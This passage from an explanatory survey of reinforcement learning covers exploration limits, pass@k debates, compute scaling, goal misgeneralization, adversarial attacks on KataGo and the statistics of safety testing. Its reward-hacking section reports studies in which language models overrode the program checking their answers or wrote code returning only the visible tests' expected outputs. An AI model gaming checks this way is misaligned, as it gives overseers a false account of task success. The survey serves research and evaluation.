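| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Mathematics: the same model, boosted | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
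| Mathematics: the same model, suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the quotation task, the model with a starting rate of 3.5 per cent made no progress for about 40 updates, then learned the task almost perfectly. Models that started at 0.5 per cent or below mostly failed. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model succeeded once its starting rate was raised to 8 per cent.

However, there is no clear threshold for the starting pass rate. The mathematics model started at 3.9 per cent, slightly above the successful quotation model, but reached only 10.2 per cent with the pass/fail reward. Clay and colleagues attribute this to how rarely it produced a complete solution. But at a pass rate of 3.9 per cent, nearly half of all groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one, so rarity alone does not seem to explain the result.

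Partial credit made the largest difference on the mathematics problem, where the final pass rate rose from 10.2 to 92.2 per cent. Designing that reward required detailed knowledge of the solution. The five steps earned at most 0.6 in total, the correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118 also earned 0.6 because it results from mistakenly counting the point (0, 0) twice. The reward also penalised repetition and bad formatting. A developer could not write such a reward for a problem that nobody had solved. Patel notes that DeepSeek also reported difficulty finding useful intermediate rewards for language models.

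Even with this reward, the suppressed model never found the answer. It learned to collect the partial credit, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without answering 117, but its pass rate stayed at zero.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

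Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, and its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 99.4 per cent. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

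Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. At k = 128 on one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version.

The base models could have achieved such a result by reaching the right number through bad reasoning. To test this, the researchers read the solutions to problems that a model had solved on less than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and, leaving out one ambiguous case, for five of six harder competition problems. Lucky guesses therefore account for little of the base models' success on the problems the researchers checked.

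Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. They found that it could increase the number of problems the model was able to solve at all. This fits the information argument, since the stronger model supplies whole solutions and a reward supplies only a score.

Other evidence suggests that training often strengthens tendencies the model already has. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work by Karan and Du in which a better way of sampling from the base model matched or beat reinforcement learning without any further training. Clay and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that a Qwen mathematics model improves when its rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can only have reinforced tendencies the model already had. The same training reduced the accuracy of OLMo 3, another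 open model, on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent.

Most replies to Yue and colleagues attribute their result to the training method. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) confirmed that standard GRPO does worse than the base model at large k. When they added a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, measured using the model's internal representations, the trained model no longer did worse. On a set of competition problems, it solved as many with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256.

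In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) got more varied answers by adding instructions, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry, to some of the training prompts. The model also learned to reproduce the successful answers without the instructions. Compared with a standard method, this improved single-attempt accuracy by 5 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but not for one with 4 billion. The instructions had not helped the larger base model solve a wider range of problems, so training had nothing new to reinforce.

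Clay and colleagues present their partial-credit result as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. They report that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one they had used to boost the other copy. But the unmodified model already solved that problem on 3.9 per cent of attempts, so it had a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. By the measure Yue and colleagues use, it had the ability before training. The models that started at zero in the same experiments stayed at zero.

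Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so pass@k can only measure what a model can do within some practical limit. Training can bring more tasks within that limit. Suppose a base model gets each of a task's 20 steps right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, like random pressing on the combination lock. If training on shorter tasks raises its success to 99 per cent per step, it will complete the whole task 82 per cent of the time. Training would only have sharpened 20 existing skills, but the model could now complete a task that was practically impossible for it before.

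Ordering tasks by difficulty uses this effect by keeping the pass rate in the range where rewards are informative. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this ordering can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Patel gives AlphaGo's self-play as another example. The program, which beat the best human Go players, trained against opponents about as strong as itself and found moves that experts had not considered.

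The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusions about how standard methods affected the open models they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, and developers of the largest models have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with that compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained mostly on mathematics and tested the models on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. In their standard setup, each update uses 768 answers of up to about 14,000 tokens. By Ord's reckoning, each update therefore gets at most 768 bits of reward information from as many as 11 million tokens.

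They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve in the amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.40 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 6 percentage points.

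Such curves can predict the rest of a long run. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The prediction covers the average pass rate on problems like those in training, which is much easier to forecast than performance on a different kind of task.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the base model. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This reduced a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model, which had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. A model that has stopped improving may therefore be limited by its training software rather than its base model. By contrast, it made little difference whether the team divided the advantages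 by the standard deviation of the group, as GRPO does, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to scale the compute used for sampling answers. The choice between sampling more answers per problem and covering more problems matters most when the problems are hard. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a group of 16 answers has a 15 per cent chance of containing a success and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance, but with the same compute the larger groups cover a quarter as many problems.

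Using a better base model can save more compute than allocating samples better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

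## Why does a high average score not settle how a policy will behave?

Khatri and colleagues could forecast the average pass rate of a long training run, but an average describes only part of how a policy will behave. A policy with a high average can still have rare, severe accidents. It can also earn its score in an unintended way, pursue the wrong goal once its surroundings change, or lose to an opponent trained against it. A test that reveals one of these failures can miss the others.

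### Rare accidents

Suppose policy A earns 100 in every episode. Policy B normally earns 101, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it has an accident and scores −1,000 instead. B's average return is

0.9999 × 101 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) ≈ 100.89,

so an algorithm that maximises the average prefers B. The algorithm is working correctly. Over 10,000 episodes, B typically gains about 10,000 on A and gives back 1,100 of it in one accident. A would be the better policy only if an accident scored below about −9,900.

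A test of 1,000 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of containing no accident. B's measured average is then exactly 101, with no variation to suggest a problem. If the test includes one accident, the measured average is 99.9 and B looks worse than A. Both results are some distance from the true average. A tester would need tens of thousands of episodes to rule out an accident this rare with reasonable confidence. A service that ran 10,000 episodes a day would have about one accident a day.

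A larger penalty doesn't help a learner that has never seen the accident. If an accident scored −1,000,000, B's true average would be about 1. But a learner that had tried B 1,000 times would probably have seen only scores of 101, and would still prefer B.

### High reward for the wrong behaviour

Unlike an accident, which lowers the return when it happens, reward hacking keeps the return high while the policy fails at its task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

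Skalse and colleagues formally defined hackable rewards in 2022, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises their definition. A reward is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another under the reward but strictly lower under the designer's true objective. The corridor robot's reward meets this definition if the harm of a fall really outweighs the value of about eight deliveries, because "always drive right" still scores higher than the cautious policy under that reward. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, so a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking in practice.

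*Countdown-Code* (2026), a controlled study of how training affects the rate of hacking, tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models at three stages: before the study's training, after supervised training on example solutions, and after reinforcement learning. In the training environment, a model could cheat by overriding the program that checked its answer. The researchers then gave the models HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, where the models cheated in another way, by writing code that just returned the answers the visible tests expected.

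Hacking increased in all three models after the supervised stage and after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, between 5 and 40 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. At 40 per cent, a model that passed the tests on 80 of 100 problems would have solved only 48 without an apparent exploit. Because the exploit differed from the one in training, the study concludes that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. Rates on a harder set of problems were lower but followed a similar pattern.

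*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also links hacking to reinforcement learning. It finds substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. This is only one pair of models, so it is weaker evidence than the staged comparison.

A more efficient learning algorithm would not solve the problem, because it would only find the high-scoring behaviour sooner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds, originally built for safety research, to language models. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures in these worlds, and the paper argues that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. The suppressed mathematics model of Clay and colleagues similarly settled into earning only partial credit.

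Evidence on whether newer models hack less is mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, but the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text games and found that most hacked more as the tasks became harder, and that telling them to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it. The fall over time and the rise with difficulty could both be true, since a fixed set of problems becomes easier as models improve. If that explains the falling rate, a low rate on today's tests would not carry over to harder work.

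### The wrong goal in a new situation

Even with the right reward, a policy may not work outside the situations it trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much variety agents need. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, so that researchers can test agents on levels not used in training. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels.

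In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, an average of 2 million per level with 100 levels and 20,000 per level with 10,000, so the improvement came from more varied experience. Larger networks also generalised better.

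The team then trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in Atari games. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. Randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about how to play levels in general.

Those agents failed on new levels because they could not play them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a different failure, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a Procgen game where the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

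Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't prevent this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports it in an agent trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents needed to play new levels well.

"Go to the coin" and "go right" require the same actions on every training level, so a policy that follows either rule gets the same observations and rewards. The algorithm computes its updates from those observations, actions and rewards, so the training data cannot determine which rule the policy learns, however long training lasts. That depends on which rule is easier for the network and algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favour goals that rely on simpler features or that the agent can make progress on more often. Testing on new levels from the same generator would not show which rule the policy had learned, because the coin would still be on the right.

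Sometimes the training data don't show which goal the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, but the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

The two goals need not match perfectly in training. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

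Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, and in CoinRun this network gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. It gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, so an engineer relying on it would have concluded that the policy's goal was the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases.

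To distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence, Langosco and colleagues require two things: the reward in the new environment is low, and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where τ is the sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability of that sequence averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over policies with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and one that got stuck with probability 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

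These failures differ from reward hacking in that the agent earns low reward. An operator who could still measure the reward after deployment would notice that the CoinRun agent was missing coins, but would not detect the racing boat's failure this way because its reward was high.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Placing the coin at random revealed the CoinRun agent's failure. Other failures are so rare in ordinary use that random tests would almost never find them, but an opponent can learn to cause them reliably.

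In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the number of search steps is called its visits. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

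A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

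The team then trained a new adversary against the protected program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's compute. It won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unprotected program with 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top KataGo bot on a public server.

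KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A simple way of judging whether a group of stones is safe would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so the network has little data from which to learn the more complicated rule that also handles rings. Such a ring is as rare as the accident in the earlier example, but an adversary can create one in almost every game. The developer also suspected that the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, contributed to the problem.

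*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's own training already included the first, which started a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from ring positions. For the second, the team alternately trained an adversary and KataGo against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to test whether convolution was to blame.

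The old adversary won few or no games against any of the three. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Visits used by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
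| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks except the gift attack used a ring, and they differed in ways that human players find unimportant. The transformer also lost, so convolution alone can't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have a reason to try such positions.

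The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5 per cent of the defended program's compute, but its win rate fell to 4 per cent when that program used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when the network used 65,536 visits.

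A later network that combines convolutional and transformer layers resists the original attack better than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) played 720 games against the original ring adversary from 24 fixed openings. The attack succeeded in 23.9 per cent of games against the combined network, compared with 70.4 per cent against the convolutional one. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. The researchers did not train a new adversary against either network, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack.

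Another player can expose a policy's weaknesses without being hostile. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A policy trained with a copy of itself scored 240 with that copy, but 4.6 with a partner that had learned to expose its weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and when the new partner didn't, each cook waited for the other to get out of the way. A person who didn't know the convention might cause the same problem.

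### One method, many policies

The scores in a research paper usually describe a training method, but an operator deploys a single policy. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies of very different quality.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, drew attention to how much results can vary with the random seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes their most surprising result. They ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility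 of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found the same effect on a simulated running robot, and noted that some published code searches for the best seed. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting uncertainty ranges alongside the interquartile mean, the measure that Feigenbaum and colleagues used on Atari 100K.

Training with more seeds gives a better estimate of a method's average score, but that average may not describe any policy the method produces. Suppose nine runs out of ten produce a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the tenth produces one that succeeds half the time. The method averages 94.1 per cent. An operator who trains once has a one in ten chance of getting the bad policy, and can find out only by testing it. *Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for the result of a single run, to distinguish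 it from the method.

When an operator trains several policies and keeps the one with the best test score, that score tends to overstate the policy's true success rate. Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 90 per cent and are tested on 100 episodes each. The best of them will typically score about 94 per cent through luck alone, so the operator should test it again on new episodes before relying on that figure. Retraining produces a new policy that needs its own tests, even if the method is the same.

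Running more seeds does not expose a failure that all the runs share. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents pursued the wrong goals consistently across seeds.

### How far more varied training helps

A common reply is that overly narrow training causes these failures and more variety would remove them. Procgen supports this for basic competence, and CoinRun supports it for goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

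The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

The type of variety matters as well. CoinRun's levels already had different layouts, obstacles and enemies, and the extra variety helped because the researchers knew the coin's position was the problem. In a real task, a designer may not know which features always occur together in the training data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tests whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from the way it was trained, using more than 100 training procedures and over 250 test environments for each.

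Adversaries can automatically find situations missing from a program's training, but training them can take a lot of compute. In the nine-round defence, it took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they propose developing ways to find attacks with less compute. But even the program that had trained against nine successive adversaries lost to new versions of an attack that people can easily learn to avoid.

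More varied training can also help with rare accidents if designers know which situations lead to them and start more episodes there, as KataGo's developer did with rings. It helps much less with reward hacking, because if a model can override the checker on every task, adding more tasks only gives it more practice at doing so.

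## How much testing would it take to bound a failure rate?

A tester who wants to rule out rare accidents can work out in advance how many trials that will take. Suppose a policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. The probability that n episodes pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

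because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. So n episodes without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95 per cent describes the test: a policy whose true rate was at or above the bound would pass at most one time in twenty.

For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995 episodes with no failures. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4,740 episodes to support the same claim. Even a policy that fails half as often as the target rate, once in 2,000 episodes, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, a policy would have to fail only about once in 58,000 episodes.

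Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Their targets were the rates of death and injury on US roads in 2013, and they assumed 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The table also includes a robot that needs two minutes per episode, and a target of one failure in a billion flight hours, a figure associated with the most serious failures of airliner systems.

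| Target rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 episodes | 2,995 episodes | 4 days for one robot |
| 77 reported injuries in 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months for 100 cars |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years for 1,000 aircraft |

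These are minimum figures because they assume that nothing goes wrong. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Fleets that carry passengers collect miles much faster, but only after the cars are in service.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the normal distribution when crashes are few. The estimates include a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers. The criticism is right for small numbers, because with no crashes the normal formula gives an upper limit of zero on the crash rate, which would mean the car could never crash. But it hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure, because that distance would include more than 40 deaths. It doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile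 figure, which does not rely on the normal distribution.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every episode as an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose a delivery robot completes 100 episodes in each of 30 buildings without a failure. If failures happen by chance in any episode, the test contains 3,000 independent trials and bounds the failure rate at one in 1,000. But if the robot fails only in buildings with a certain kind of glass door, and fails there every time, the test contains only 30 independent trials and shows only that fewer than about one building in ten has such a door.

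The policy also has to stay the same. If the developers of the 100 cars release new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles before the next one replaces it. A month without a death would bound that version's death rate at 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Adding up the miles of all versions would bound their average death rate, but the latest version could be much worse than average.

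An engineer can keep some of the old evidence by showing that an update changes little. If the old and new policies take the same actions throughout an episode, they have the same outcome, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + P(actions differ) × P(failure, given that they differ).

Suppose the update changes the robot's actions in 1 per cent of episodes. To keep the added risk below one in 1,000, the engineer has to show that the new policy fails in fewer than one in ten of those episodes, which takes about 30 failure-free tests. This works for a small correction to one rule but is less useful after retraining a neural network, which can change the policy's actions slightly in almost every situation.

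### Testing where failures are likely

Most random tests are uninformative because nothing dangerous happens in them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) looked for a way to skip those tests, using a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. After training on about 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid policy fell once in every 110,000. A tester picking starting positions at random would therefore need more episodes than training used to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

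The team trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished policy fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so they trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the policy, which had failed much more often during training. The tester draws many starting conditions, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor.

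Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was simpler and usually beat random testing too. But one humanoid policy had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others.

Finding a failure quickly doesn't show how common it is. To estimate the failure rate, a tester who deliberately chose hard cases has to correct for that choice. Suppose 1 per cent of starting conditions are hard, and the policy fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest, so its true failure rate is one in 1,000. A tester who draws half of 1,000 tests from the hard conditions will see about 50 failures. Hard conditions are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as a fiftieth of one. The corrected total is about 1 failure in 1,000 tests, which matches the true rate. A thousand random tests would also give the right rate on average, but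 they would produce only one failure on average, and more than a third of such sets would produce none.

This is the importance sampling that off-policy learning uses, applied to starting conditions instead of actions. With it, Uesato and colleagues needed 14 to 34 times fewer episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing ended with no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing between those 36. The guided method quickly found failures in the weak versions and selected a policy more than three times as reliable.

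The saving depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate it as safe, and the tester will probably underestimate the risk. So a search that finds no failures doesn't by itself bound the failure rate. The estimate also covers only situations that can occur in ordinary use, weighted by how often they occur. The ring attack on KataGo would barely affect it, because ordinary opponents almost never build the ring.

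### Making traffic more dangerous

In driving, the danger often comes from what other vehicles do during the episode, which the starting conditions don't determine. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the surrounding traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Most vehicles behave as in recorded human driving, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. On a simulated highway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 tests instead of once in 6.3 million. The crash-rate estimate weights each crash by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test.

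Training the traffic network was itself a reinforcement learning problem with a very rare reward, and in one experiment a standard algorithm made no progress on it. The team removed the steps in which no crash was close, which were 99.3 per cent of the total, and the network learned from the rest.

The table compares the tests needed with and without such guidance. The driving simulator and humanoid figures come from Uesato and colleagues, and the others from Feng and colleagues.

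| System | Aim | Ordinary tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving simulator | Rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Simulated highway | Rate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | Rate within 30% | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
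| Real car, highway track | Rate within 30% | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | Rate within 30% | 21 million | 117 |

The real car was a Lincoln running open-source driving software. It drove on an empty test track while its software received simulated vehicles as if they were on the track.

For the weights to give the right answer, the test must be able to produce every crash that normal traffic could produce. One version of the training method failed in practice and underestimated the crash rate, so the team had to check the guided estimates against hundreds of millions of ordinary simulated tests. The estimate also depends on the traffic model. Feng and colleagues modelled vehicle movements and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather, so a car would get the same estimate whether or not it could see a stopped lorry in fog.

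### Judging a policy from logged data

A hospital or an advertiser may have records of many past decisions and want to know how a new policy would have done, without running it. Importance sampling does this by multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities, which turns the new policy's average return into an average over the logs:

J(new) = Σ P_new(τ) G(τ) = Σ P_old(τ) · [P_new(τ) / P_old(τ)] · G(τ) = E_old[w(τ) G(τ)].

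As before, the weight w is the product of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) over the steps of the episode. The analyst needs to know the old policy's probability of choosing each action. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

Suppose the logs come from a policy that chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them 90 to 10. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average of these factors is 1, as it should be, and the average of their squares is

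½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64.

After 20 steps, the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000, so a million logged episodes are roughly as useful as 50 episodes of running the new policy.

The reason is that the logs contain few episodes like the ones the new policy would produce. The new policy would take its preferred action at least 17 times out of 20 in 87 per cent of episodes, but the old policy did so in only about one episode in 800. A logged episode in which each action was taken ten times has a weight of 0.00004, while one with the preferred action at every step has a weight of about 128,000. If rewards are positive and the log is small, the estimate is usually far too low and occasionally enormous.

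An alternative that avoids the long product is to fit a value function to the logs. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) shows that even when the values of every policy are exactly linear in d known features, and the logs cover every direction in feature space equally well, the number of samples needed can be exponential in d. The same linearity makes the number polynomial if the learner has a simulator it can query anywhere.

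In the paper's hard example, every state has only one action, so there are no decisions to make. The state to be evaluated leads down through a chain of states that never appear in the logs. The features are exact and relate the values of these missing states to the values of logged ones, so a perfect estimate at the bottom of the chain would determine the value at the top. But with γ = 0.99 and 100 features, the chain can have 50 levels, each of which multiplies any error by about 1.4. A difference of 1 in the value at the top then corresponds to a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the average reward at the bottom, where individual rewards are 1 or −1. Detecting that difference takes more than 10¹⁸ samples. If the logs cover the features slightly less evenly, no amount of data is enough.

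Chen and colleagues cite a related lower bound of (d/2)ᴴ samples for episodes with H steps, which is 10 billion for 20 features and ten steps. They also prove that if the states the policy visits are sufficiently similar to those in the logs, the number of samples ordinary least squares needs grows roughly as d²/ε⁴ in typical cases. An analyst can rarely confirm that condition from the logs alone, because it concerns states that may be missing from them.

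### Changing a policy only when the data support it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a lower confidence bound on a new policy's average return by weighting logged episodes. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) uses this bound in a learning algorithm. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return, often the current policy's, and a probability δ. The algorithm either returns a policy or reports that it has found no solution, and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

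It sets aside four-fifths of the logged episodes for the test. On the remaining fifth, it searches for the policy it expects to earn the most among those it expects to pass. It then computes the lower bound for that candidate on the data it set aside, and returns the candidate if the bound is above the minimum. Using the same data for the search and the test would invalidate the result. If an algorithm tried 20 bad policies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed.

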